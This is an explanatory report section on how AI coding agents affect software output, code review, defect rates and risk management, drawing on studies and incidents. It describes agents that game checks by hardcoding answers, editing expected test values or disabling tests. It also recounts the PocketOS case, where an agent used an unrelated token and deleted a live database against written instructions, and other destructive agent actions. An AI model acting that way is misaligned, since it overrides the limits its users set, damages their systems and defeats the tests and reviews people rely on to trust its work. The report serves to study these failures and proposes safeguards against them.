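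Code that people would not have bothered to write by hand could have a similar effect. If half of the merged code is worth only a tenth as much per line, the useful amount is again about 4.4 times the old level. If both problems apply, the useful amount is only about 2.4 times the old level, and research output rises by a factor of about 1.55. This correction may be too large, because the formula already assumes each extra line is worth less than the one before.

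Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the increase, because Anthropic's output per person kept rising after AI was already writing most of the code. It went from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times and then eight times. But people who no longer read all the code may not notice it getting longer. Kwa's central estimate of the gain is about 2.5 times, after allowing for AI speeding up low-stakes code more than important code. A doubling is plausible, but counts of merged lines can't establish it.

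Anthropic said in April that AI had sped up its overall progress by well under a factor of two. Overall progress also depends on computing power, so it can speed up less than each researcher's output does. Kwa cites an estimate under which a 2.83-fold gain in each researcher's output would speed up overall progress only 1.77-fold.

### Finding the limiting stage

A team can start by measuring where its changes spend their time. LinearB, a company that sells tools for this, divides the time a change takes into coding, waiting for a reviewer, review, and waiting to reach users. The billing team's figures might look like this:

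| Average working days per change | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 | 1 |
| Waiting for a reviewer | 1 | 3 |
| Review | 1 | 1.5 |
| Waiting for release | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 10.5 |

The longest wait may delay changes without limiting how many the team releases. This team releases every ten working days, so a merged change waits five days on average, regardless of how many changes there are. More frequent releases would get each change to customers sooner but would not increase the number of changes. The wait for a reviewer is more worrying because it has tripled.

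The team should next count how many changes enter and leave each stage every week. If 30 pull requests enter review and 20 leave, review is probably the limit. The team can test this by adding a third reviewer for a few weeks. If finished work increases, review was the limit. If the queue moves to final testing, testing is the next limit.

These figures don't cover work done before coding starts. If developers keep running out of issues that the accountants have settled, faster review won't help much. Jellyfish also notes that developers may spend the time they save on testing or overdue repairs. The team would then produce no more features than before, even though nothing was delaying its work.

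Teams also run into limits at different stages. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey in which 45% of engineers and engineering leaders called review capacity their biggest bottleneck. More than half did not choose review, even though the survey's sponsor sells AI code review. O'Reilly describes data from CircleCI, a service that builds and tests code, showing heavy activity on separate branches but flat or falling activity on the main codebase. O'Reilly also reports that the team behind Claude Code is now slowed by verification, review and security rather than by writing code.

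### Speeding up review and reorganising the work

In the worked example, doubling the code increased output by 21% at the next stage and 9% at the stage after that. If reviewers also became twice as productive, the reviewed output would double, and the stage after review would produce 21% more. Chen and Stratton simulated a similar change over five years. According to Woodruff, software output in their model rises by 58% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341% if review speeds up as much as coding. The exact figures depend heavily on the model, but they suggest that a company should invest in review before it buys a faster coding agent.

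Many companies are trying to speed up review with AI. In the survey Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on agents to review code those agents had written. By March 2026, nearly 80% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's data had used AI review tools, but Pipeline Mag reports that the tools appeared on only about 11% of pull requests. There is little evidence yet on how much AI review helps.

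Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Those who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up with the volume of pull requests. The tools may still help, since developers with the most to review may be the most likely to try them. In the survey, 71% said their own reviewing had shifted towards questions like design and intent, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem.

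A company can also speed up approvals by reviewing changes less carefully. Woodruff warns that a chart of approval times would look the same whether review had become more efficient or less thorough. A team that speeds up review should also track the errors that reviewers miss.

The developers in Newman and colleagues' survey rated other measures as more helpful. They wanted their organisations to give reviewing more support and resources, and code authors to do more of the checking before they submit a change. The billing team could ask authors to run an AI review first and fix what it finds, so that the human reviewer sees only the improved version.

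Hiring more reviewers may not help quickly. Woodruff reports that people who already knew the code carried out 83% of reviews in Chen and Stratton's data. If only two people understand a company's billing system, teaching a third may help more than hiring five reviewers who don't know it.

Larger gains may require a company to change who does which steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can do several adjacent steps as a "chain". Suppose an agent writes a change, a person prepares the test data, and the agent runs the tests. The work changes hands twice. If the agent becomes good enough to prepare the data, both handovers disappear, so a small improvement in AI can bring a large gain. To avoid handovers, it may even make sense to give the agent a step that a person does slightly better.

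In the interviews for Anthropic's study, the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it, which fits this idea. Interviews can't measure the size of the gains, but a team can try the idea with little effort. The accountants could write down the correct dates for a dozen sample invoices before anyone starts coding, and the agent could turn them into tests. The reviewer would no longer have to ask the accountants which date is right.

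## Measuring errors in AI-assisted code

When a team releases more changes, it also releases more mistakes, unless each change contains fewer of them or the team catches a larger share. To find out which is happening, the team has to decide what counts as an error and what to divide the count by.

### Kinds of error

Suppose an agent's repair to the billing program dates London invoices in New York time. If a test covers London, the test fails while the agent is still working, and the mistake takes a few minutes to fix. If no test covers London but a reviewer spots the problem, it is a defect found in review. If the reviewer misses it too, it becomes an escaped defect, an error that passes every check and reaches users. The team may then revert the change or merge a second one that corrects it.

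A worse fault might stop the program from sending invoices at all. This is a production failure, in which the live system stops working properly and needs urgent repair. Other faults have no noticeable effect for months, such as a security flaw that may harm nobody until an attacker finds it. Code can also produce the right dates but be so tangled that the next change takes twice as long, which developers call a loss of maintainability.

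| Kind of error | Usual base | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Test failure | Per submitted change | Agents run tests many times, so more failures may only mean more testing |
| Defect found in review | Per reviewed pull request | A careless reviewer finds fewer |
| Escaped defect | Per merged pull request and per month | Users may take weeks to notice it, or never report it |
| Revert | Per merged pull request | Teams correct many faults with a new change instead |
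| Security flaw | Per line changed | Scanners also flag harmless code |
| Production failure | Per release and per month | One release may contain many changes |
| Loss of maintainability | Per file or project, over time | Scores only approximate how hard the code is to change |

Test failures and review findings can rise because the team has started checking more carefully, so neither is a good measure of quality by itself. Escaped defects and production failures are closest to what users experience, but they are the hardest to study from outside because public codebases seldom record them.

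### The same errors on different bases

The number of defects that reach users each month is the product of three figures:

escaped defects = changes submitted × share with a defect × share of those defects that the checks miss

Suppose the billing team submits 100 pull requests a month, 10% of them contain a defect, and its checks miss 30% of the defects. Three defects escape each month. The team then adopts agents and submits 200 pull requests, with the same share of defects and equally good checks. Six now escape. The pull requests are also longer than before, and only some of the extra work turns into finished issues:

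| | Before agents | With agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per month | 100 | 200 | Twice as many |
| Lines changed per month | 5,000 | 16,000 | 3.2 times as many |
| Issues finished per month | 50 | 57 | 14% more |
| Escaped defects per month | 3 | 6 | Twice as many |
| Escaped defects per 100 pull requests | 3 | 3 | None |
| Escaped defects per 1,000 lines | 0.6 | 0.375 | 38% lower |
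| Escaped defects per 100 finished issues | 6 | 10.5 | 75% higher |

A company selling a coding agent could truthfully advertise that defects per line fell by more than a third, even as complaints to the support desk doubled. Defects per line is the easiest measure to make look good, because wordier code lowers it without making the software more reliable.

To get back to three escaped defects a month, the team would have to halve the share of changes with a defect, or catch 85% of defects instead of 70%. If its reviewers are overstretched and catch only 60%, eight defects will escape each month.

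### Fixes that follow a merged change

Researchers who can't observe escaped defects often look for later changes that repair earlier ones. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) did this for pull requests merged into popular open-source projects between December 2024 and June 2025. They found that 20.9% of agents' pull requests and 14.7% of people's were followed within 30 days by a fix that touched at least one of the same files. They then used a language model to judge whether each fix repaired the earlier change, and checked a sample of its judgements. Counting only the fixes that the model judged to be repairs lowered the rates to 3.68% for agents and 2.34% for people.

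Within the same project, the odds that a merged change would need a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The comparison doesn't hold the type of task constant, so part of the gap may come from what people chose to give to agents. About 70% of the fixes to agents' changes came from the agent that made the change, so many of them may have taken people little time. A team that copies this method should have someone check the matches between fixes and earlier changes, because counting every later fix to the same file would have overstated the error rate about sixfold.

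Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Later changes replaced lines written by AI agents about as often as lines written by people, but corrective changes replaced the agents' lines at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

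That 49% has a wide interval, from 5% to 112%, and depends on correctly guessing why someone changed a line. Xia and Miller mostly inferred the reason from file types and keywords in the description of the change, and used a language model for unclear cases. Their labels agreed closely with a person's on 100 commits. But when Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) repeated the design on other data in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the result changed with the method of classification. In their data, keyword rules agreed with people much less closely than language models did. The finding that agents' changes need more repairs is still fairly credible, because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues reached a similar result using a different method.

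Reverts are less informative. Xia and Miller estimated a 42% higher revert rate for lines written by agents, but the true rate could be anywhere from 43% lower to 3.5 times as high. At the company that ordered its engineers to double their output, reverts stayed at about the same share of pull requests.

Neither result is a good measure of delivery stability, which is how often a release causes a failure in the live system and how long the team takes to recover. Ten reverted changes may have done less harm than one that took a service down for a day. A company has to get its failure rates and recovery times from its own incident records.

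### Code that people soon rewrite

Some studies treat early rewriting as a sign of poor quality. In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (2026), Popescu and colleagues checked whether the lines in the first commit of each pull request from five agents were unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks. People's commits survived intact more often than any agent's, though the differences were small.

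Other researchers have found no difference, or the opposite. To find out why, Rahman and colleagues analysed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to count lines or whole pull requests. For agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, almost none of the analyses showed that people changed the agents' code sooner than human code. For Devin, an agent that works alone, the result depended on the statistical method. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses showed that people changed Devin's code sooner when the researchers treated every line as independent evidence. Only three did when they allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together, which is no more than chance would produce.

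The allowance is reasonable, because one developer's decision can replace a thousand lines in a single commit. Even a firm result would be hard to interpret, since people rewrite good code when business requirements change and leave bad code alone when nobody uses it or dares to touch it. Counting fixes would be a better way for a team to measure errors.

### Warnings, complexity and security flaws

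Static analysis tools examine code without running it to find likely mistakes, and can score how difficult the code is to follow. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used such a tool to compare 806 open-source projects that adopted the Cursor editor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. In the Cursor projects, warnings rose by 30% and complexity by 41%. Both stayed high after the initial burst of extra output faded. Projects that had built up more warnings and complexity tended to slow down later.

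Agarwal and colleagues applied the same method to projects that adopted agents, mostly in spring and summer 2025. They separated projects that had already used AI editors from those with no sign of earlier AI use:

| Change after adopting agents | No earlier AI editor (401 projects) | Earlier AI editor (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | 77% more | No clear change |
| Warnings | 18% more | 19% more, possibly by chance |
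| Complexity | 35% higher | 43% higher |

Some of the added complexity in the first group could come from having more code. This can't explain the added complexity in the second group, which added no more lines than before. But complexity in the second group was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so agents can't have caused all of it. That group also had only 73 projects to compare with.

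*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used static analysis to compare code before and after each of 302,579 commits that carried the signature of an AI tool. The commits came from 6,299 open-source projects. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, and together they introduced 484,366. Of these problems, 89% were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without making it fail.

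Correctness problems made up 6% of the total, or almost 29,000, but they came from just 1,650 commits, about one in 180. The average number of problems per commit therefore reflects a few very bad commits more than a typical one. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. About 23% of the problems the researchers could trace remained in the latest version of the code.

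Liu and colleagues didn't examine human commits, so their figures can't show whether AI does better or worse than people. About 14% of the problems in a sample they checked by hand were false alarms. Their examples show how the more serious mistakes happen. In one, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, so the program crashed when it reached that line. In another, Copilot put a table name supplied by the user straight into a database query, which could let an attacker run their own commands. The maintainer removed the flaw several weeks later.

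Xia and Miller found that, per line of source code, agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings as people's (interval 1.08 to 1.21) and 1.51 times as many severe ones (1.33 to 1.70). The total number of warnings also depends on how much code a team writes. If agents wrote all of a team's code and the team produced 44% more lines, as Chen and Stratton's firms did, it would get about 2.2 times as many severe warnings a month (1.44 × 1.51). A warning marks a risky pattern, though, and many such patterns never become exploitable.

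*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), a controlled experiment, found no loss of maintainability in code written with AI. It had 151 participants, 95% of them professionals. Some developers added a feature to a Java web application with AI, and others did so without it. The researchers then randomly assigned these solutions to new developers, who had to extend them without AI. The new developers took about as long and wrote code of about the same quality whether or not the first developer had used AI.

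Random assignment makes this experiment stronger evidence of cause and effect than the studies of open-source projects. But it took place in late 2024, before agents were common, and involved a single feature. It couldn't detect a problem that builds up over months as a project takes in much more code. Line for line, AI code may be no harder to change, but a project could still become harder to maintain because it grows faster than people can tidy it. The lead author works at CodeScene, a code-analysis company whose quality score the experiment used, although the completion-time result doesn't depend on that score.

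### How checks fail

An agent that writes both the code and the tests can build the same mistaken assumption into both. If the assumption is that every invoice uses New York time, the test for a London invoice will expect the New York date, and the code will pass. The team is safer if the expected dates come from someone who knows them, such as the accountants with their sample invoices.

Tests that people have screened can also be too weak. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, counted the published results of 39 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark whose tests people had checked for fairness. Of the changes that had passed, 18.6% failed a stronger set of tests, but not all of these failures were real errors. A language model reviewed a sample of 55 changes that the researchers had classed as wrong. It judged that the failed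 test checked for something the issue clearly required in only six cases, and for something the issue did not require in 32. Tests can therefore be too strict as well as too weak, and someone has to compare a test with the original request to tell which it is.

Reviewers may approve changes without reading them properly. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the problem isn't simply that people ignore agents' work. In open-source projects with pull requests from both agents and people, at least one person took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of people's. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests.

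Many changes also get no independent approval. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the account that submitted the change also merged it in 77.5% of agents' merged pull requests and 57.6% of people's. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers open-source projects in AI research, reports that human reviewers now write fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those with no trace of AI. Among pull requests from accounts that submit them in bulk, the share that got any review fell below 30%.

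The share of agents' changes that a team merges is a poor measure of the quality of those changes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make software run faster and found that the best predictor of a merge was how the project had treated agents' earlier pull requests. Whether the agent had supplied tests or speed measurements made no detectable difference.

An agent may also pass a test without doing the task. If the team tells it to make the March and January invoice tests pass, it could write code that returns the right answer only for those two invoices. It could also edit the expected dates or turn the tests off.

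A team can make this kind of cheating harder by keeping some tests where the agent can't read or edit them, and by requiring a person to approve any change to an existing test. A reviewer can also try an input that isn't in any test, such as an invoice from Tokyo.

### How accurate AI reviewers are

AI reviewers catch some errors that tests miss, but they miss many others. In November 2026, Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that agents had made to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by the researchers' final labels. The reviewers could read the codebase, run commands and write their own tests. They worked at low, medium or high effort, a setting that controls how much the model does before it answers.

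| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Wrong changes accepted, high effort | Correct changes rejected, high effort | Average cost per review, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% | 12 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% | 5 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% | 1 cent |

The lead author's company makes a tool that uses AI to review every change, so these unflattering results run against its interest. The results may be a little too harsh, because many of the "wrong" changes failed tests that the issue may not have justified. Without those, only 23 wrong changes remain, too few to show reliably whether more effort helps.

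A reviewer with these failings can still be worth using. Shen and colleagues calculate that if 16.7% of incoming changes are wrong, 8.8% of the changes Opus accepts at high effort will be wrong. That cuts the error rate almost in half for 12 cents per change, but it doesn't justify merging a change just because an AI approved it.

A second review by the same model may add little. When Opus reviewed 20 of the changes again, it reached the same verdict every time. By contrast, if two reviewers each missed 45% of errors independently, only about 20% would get past both. A person who knows the business, or a test written by someone else, is more likely to catch errors the first review missed.

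*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI code reviewers on 174 known defects from open-source Python projects. Each reviewer examined the pull requests that had introduced the defects. The best systems, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the defects and nearly half of the severe ones. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A team could therefore find a reviewer's comments useful without realising that it misses most bugs.

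These models are older than Claude 5.5. Shen and colleagues' reviewers could also see the issue, so they knew what the change was supposed to do, which may partly explain why they caught more.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) measured how developers respond to AI reviewers rather than whether the reviewers are right. The study covered 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. The adopted AI suggestions also added more complexity to the code than the adopted human ones.

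*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers acted on a much higher share of AI review comments, about 71%. That figure includes any comment that a person marked as resolved, a looser definition than that of Zhong and colleagues, who looked for the suggested code in the merged version. When developers explained why they had left a comment unresolved, they mostly said the suggestion was wrong or they had written the code that way on purpose.

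*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for giving up human review altogether. It claims that agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply, and that people reading changes on a screen are badly placed to catch an AI's mistakes and can't keep up with its output. The argument about volume is hard to dismiss. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Pereira and colleagues gave the same changes to human reviewers, so a hurried person might miss even more. But an AI reviewer that accepts 45% of bad changes isn't reliable enough to replace people.

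### What is known about current tools, and what to track

Nobody has published a dependable error rate for the agents of late 2026 in ordinary company work. The most recent data comparing agents' code with human code ends in May 2026, and several comparisons cover only tools from 2025. They suggest that, in open-source projects, agents' changes needed correcting about one and a half times as often as people's. That figure is based on two estimates, both of which are also consistent with only a slight difference. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes per change, but developers use them to make more and larger changes.

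A single team can't settle the question from its own records. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, between 2.34% and 3.68%, it would need about 2,500 changes by agents and 2,500 by people. The billing team would take about two years to collect these, and by then it would be using different tools. It can still keep a few measures that show whether things are getting better or worse:

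- Escaped defects per month and per merged pull request, sorted by how much harm they did. The monthly count reflects what users experience, while the rate per pull request shows whether the work is becoming more reliable.
- The share of merged changes that need a fix within 30 days, with a person checking that each fix really belongs to the earlier change.
- Production failures per month and per release, and the time it takes to restore service.
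- The share of changes that someone other than the author examined, and the number of defects each check caught. The team can also slip known mistakes into trial changes to measure how many its reviewers and AI tools find.
- Severe security warnings that nobody has dealt with, and how long they have been open.
- Complexity in the files the team edits most often, since tangled code does the most damage there.

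With only a few escaped defects a month, the team will learn more from examining each one than from the average. If the London mistake got through because nobody had written down the rule about offices, the team should add the rule and a test for it. If the rule was written down but the reviewer approved the change in ten seconds, the team needs to give its reviewers fewer changes or more time.

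## Matching the amount of checking to the cost of failure

The billing team can't check every change as carefully as the riskiest one. A wrong total on a chart for one meeting may waste ten minutes, while a fault in the refund code could cost thousands of dollars. An extra hour of review is therefore worth far more on the refund code than on the chart, even if the two are equally likely to contain a mistake.

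### The five parts of a risk profile

A risk profile describes how errors in an activity do harm. For the agent's mistake with the London invoices, it might look like this:

| Part | Question to answer | London invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How likely is an error to get past every check? | Quite likely, if no test covers London |
| Severity | How much harm does it do while it lasts? | Some payments count towards the wrong month |
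| Time to detection | How long before someone notices? | Days or weeks, until a customer complains |
| Reversibility | Can anyone undo the harm? | Mostly, by reissuing invoices and correcting the accounts |
| Who bears the harm | Who pays for the error or suffers from it? | London customers and the company's accountants |

Slow detection makes most errors more expensive. If a program misdates ten invoices a day, the company has 30 to correct after three days and about 900 after three months. Reverting the change takes minutes in either case, but it doesn't correct the invoices already misdated, and the company can easily overlook the costs these impose on other people.

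### How online software keeps errors cheap

A company that runs software on its own servers can change what all its customers see within minutes. This makes several safeguards possible.

Automated tests catch some errors before release. The team can then do a staged release, giving the new version first to a small share of users, say one in a hundred. This first step is called a canary release. The team monitors failures and complaints among these users and compares them with those among everyone else. If something looks wrong, the team can turn the new feature off with a switch built into the program, called a feature flag, or roll back to the previous version.

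Suppose a fault would cost $50,000 if every customer had it for a day. If only 1% of customers had it, it would cost about $500, and if the team also noticed it within an hour, about $20. These numbers are invented and assume that harm grows in proportion to customers and time, but they illustrate how limiting the number of customers affected and noticing a fault quickly can reduce its cost.

A canary release can catch only faults that show up during the trial, so one run on a Tuesday morning won't reveal a mistake in invoices created late on the last day of the month. Monitoring for crashes will also miss a wrong date, because the program keeps running. Rolling back restores the program but not its data. If the new version has overwritten customers' addresses, the old version will send invoices to the wrong places until someone restores the addresses from a backup.

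### When delegation breaks even

Delegating a change to an agent pays if:

saving per change > rise in the chance of an escaped defect × average cost of an escaped defect

Suppose, with invented numbers, that using an agent saves $200 per change but raises the chance of an escaped defect from 2% to 3%. Over 100 changes, the team saves $20,000 and can expect one extra defect, so it breaks even if an escaped defect costs $20,000 on average. If the average is $2,000, the team gains $180 per change, and if it is $50,000, the team loses $300 per change.

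The rise in the chance of a defect is the hardest figure to estimate. One percentage point is close to the difference Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found in open-source projects, but a single team can't measure its own figure that precisely. A rise of half a point would put the break-even cost at $40,000, and a rise of two points at $10,000. A team whose defects usually cost a few hundred dollars is well below this range and doesn't need an exact figure, but a team whose defects cost about $15,000 needs a better estimate or better checks.

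The cost of failure should include harm to customers, even if they never ask for compensation. Otherwise the rule will favour delegation simply because someone else is harmed by the mistakes.

### When another check is worth buying

Another check pays if:

chance of an escaped defect × share of those defects it catches × cost of a defect > cost of the check

Suppose a review by someone who knows the business costs $20 and catches 40% of the defects that would otherwise escape. It lowers the chance of an escaped defect in the agent's changes from 3% to 1.8%. The review is worth paying for if an escaped defect costs more than about $1,700.

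The agent's changes now have fewer escaped defects than handwritten changes had before. But the same review would also improve handwritten changes, lowering their rate from 2% to 1.2%, so the team should compare all four options. These averages include the cost of defects, the $20 review where there is one, and $200 for the extra work of writing a change by hand:

| Average cost per change | If a defect costs $1,000 | If it costs $20,000 | If it costs $100,000 |
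|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $30 | $600 | $3,000 |
| Agent with extra review | $38 | $380 | $1,820 |
| By hand | $220 | $600 | $2,200 |
| By hand with extra review | $232 | $460 | $1,420 |

When defects cost little, using the agent alone is the best choice. At $20,000 per defect, the extra review saves much more than it costs. Above about $33,000, writing the change by hand and reviewing it becomes the cheapest of the four options.

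A better check can make the agent worthwhile again. If a $100 check caught 90% of defects, the agent's changes would cost $400 each on average, even at $100,000 per defect. Delegation would then save money until a defect cost $200,000, because the agent's defect rate after the check would be only 0.1 percentage points higher than the rate for handwritten code.

The share of defects a check catches has to be measured among those that the existing checks miss. A second review by the same model might catch almost nothing new, as Shen and colleagues' repeated reviews suggested. False alarms also add to the cost. If a 12-cent AI review rejects 6% of correct changes, as Opus did in their test, and each false alarm takes $15 of a developer's time, the review costs about $1 per change, which is still cheap but about eight times the original 12 cents.

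Someone also has to fix what a check finds. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to look for security flaws in widely used software. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the project had reported 37,966 findings by November, of which the public record listed only 217 as fixed. The record may miss some repairs. The developers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from a related Anthropic scanner were not vulnerabilities. Reports like these take up maintainers' time without making the software safer.

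### What the average hides

The average cost of a defect can depend on an event that a team has never seen. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 defects cost $1,000 each and the other costs $25 million, perhaps because it exposes every customer's data. The average is then about $26,000, so under the first set of invented numbers, delegation loses about $60 per change.

The team would probably conclude the opposite from its records. With six escaped defects a month, as in the earlier example, it would expect the $25 million loss about once in 14 years. Five years of records would have a 70% chance of containing no such loss. In that case, the recorded average would be $1,000, and delegation would appear to gain $190 per change.

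Even a correct estimate of the average cost can be a poor guide, because a company bankrupted by a $25 million loss can't make up for it with savings on later changes. Before estimating the average cost of a risky change, the team should ask how bad the worst plausible outcome is and whether the team can limit the damage.

Losses that happen together are also harder to handle. If each of 100 customers has an independent 1% chance of a failure, the support desk will usually deal with none, one or two. If there is a 1% chance that all 100 have a failure at once, the average number of failures is the same, but the desk may need weeks to recover. Agents could make simultaneous failures more common if many developers use the same model and it makes the same wrong assumption in all their programs. Staged release helps because customers don't all get the mistake on the same day.

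### A small mistake on eight million computers

On 19 July 2024, an error in an update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Nobody has linked the error to a coding agent, but the case shows how much damage a small software error can do even when a company has many of the safeguards that usually limit such damage.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the error to February 2024, when the company added a new way to detect attacks. Its definition listed 21 pieces of information to examine, but the program supplied only 20. The tests didn't reveal this because they accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never had to read it. Four updates in March and April worked because they also accepted any value for the 21st.

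On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released an update that required a particular value in the 21st position, but its software supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's automatic checker approved the update because the checker also assumed there would be 21. Customers' computers crashed when they tried to read the missing value. An agent that writes its own tests can fail in the same way if the tests repeat a wrong assumption in its code.

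CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains why the update reached so many computers. The company released its main program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike treated the faulty update as configuration data rather than code, and it didn't release such updates in stages.

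CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. If the company had first sent it to one device in a hundred and stopped when those crashed, the number might have been nearer 80,000.

Withdrawing the update prevented further crashes but didn't repair the computers that had already failed. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update. It has since begun releasing these updates in stages, with time between stages to gather data, and has given customers more control over when they receive them.

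So the error was easy to make and quick to notice, but hard to undo. A company that runs ordinary online software can usually restore its own servers, but here the damage was on computers belonging to other people, who had to deal with the consequences.

### Agents with access to live systems

The commands an agent runs while working can also do harm before anyone reviews its code. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account that weekend, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

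The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. When some login details didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It found an access token, which works like a password for programs, in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions.

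Railway's system accepted the command without requiring confirmation. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the agent deleted both in nine seconds. When people arrived to collect rental cars the next morning, the businesses had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and began reconstructing the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the company restored the database and that the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway also extended its 48-hour delay on permanent deletion to prevent a repeat. Early accounts such as 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* describe three months of bookings as lost, so they overstate the final damage, but the incident did disrupt customers that weekend.

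Crane blames Cursor and Railway and had contacted lawyers, so his account isn't neutral, but Railway confirms the main facts about the token and the command. Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because the model wrote it afterwards. The more useful detail is that the agent ran the command despite written instructions not to run destructive ones.

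The case suggests several safeguards that don't depend on the agent following instructions:

- Give the agent only the access its task requires, and keep other passwords and tokens where it can't read them.
- Require a confirmation for deletions that the agent can't complete by itself.
- Keep a backup that the same account can't delete, and practise restoring it.
- Delay permanent deletion, so that people have time to notice a mistake.

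A human approval step is weaker than it looks if people approve commands without reading them, as many of Wu and colleagues' respondents did.

Crane cites another case, from December 2025, in which a user told a Cursor agent not to run anything and it then deleted files and shut down running programs. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database in July 2026 after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups restored only some of the data.

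Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security software, and the count can't show how common such damage is, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed safely or how many companies didn't disclose damage. But with this many cases, a team shouldn't treat the PocketOS deletion as a one-off.

### Security flaws and data that nobody can take back

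A company can fix a security flaw in minutes, but it can't undo the harm once attackers have copied customers' records. Those customers bear much of the harm and may not learn of it for months.

The security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 newly recorded vulnerabilities by mid-November 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025 (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). VulnCheck thinks researchers found most of them with the help of AI.

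APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes the rise in reported flaws to AI-assisted discovery and changes in how organisations report them. The rise doesn't mean that software became twice as dangerous or that coding agents created the additional flaws, because researchers may find a flaw years after someone wrote the code. A higher count can even be good news if people fix the flaws before attackers find them.

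Attackers use only a small share of recorded flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* counted 495 flaws for which the first evidence of real attacks appeared between January and June, equal to 1.4% of the flaws recorded in that period and down from 1.9% a year earlier. According to VulnCheck, about 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, about as many as in 2024 and 2025. Attacks on some of the newer flaws may still come to light.

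The average is again a poor guide to any particular program. OpenEMR is free software for patient records that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how VulnCheck set up decoy copies in seven countries after new flaws in the program received official reference numbers on 8 November. Attackers began using five of the flaws within 24 hours. They made more than 1,000 attacks over the next 23 days and stole database passwords from the decoys.

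The experiment shows that a team may have less than a day to repair a known flaw. A week-long canary release would then leave most users exposed for too long, so the team needs a faster way to test and release security repairs. The experiment doesn't show that any clinic lost data, because the decoys held no real patients' records.

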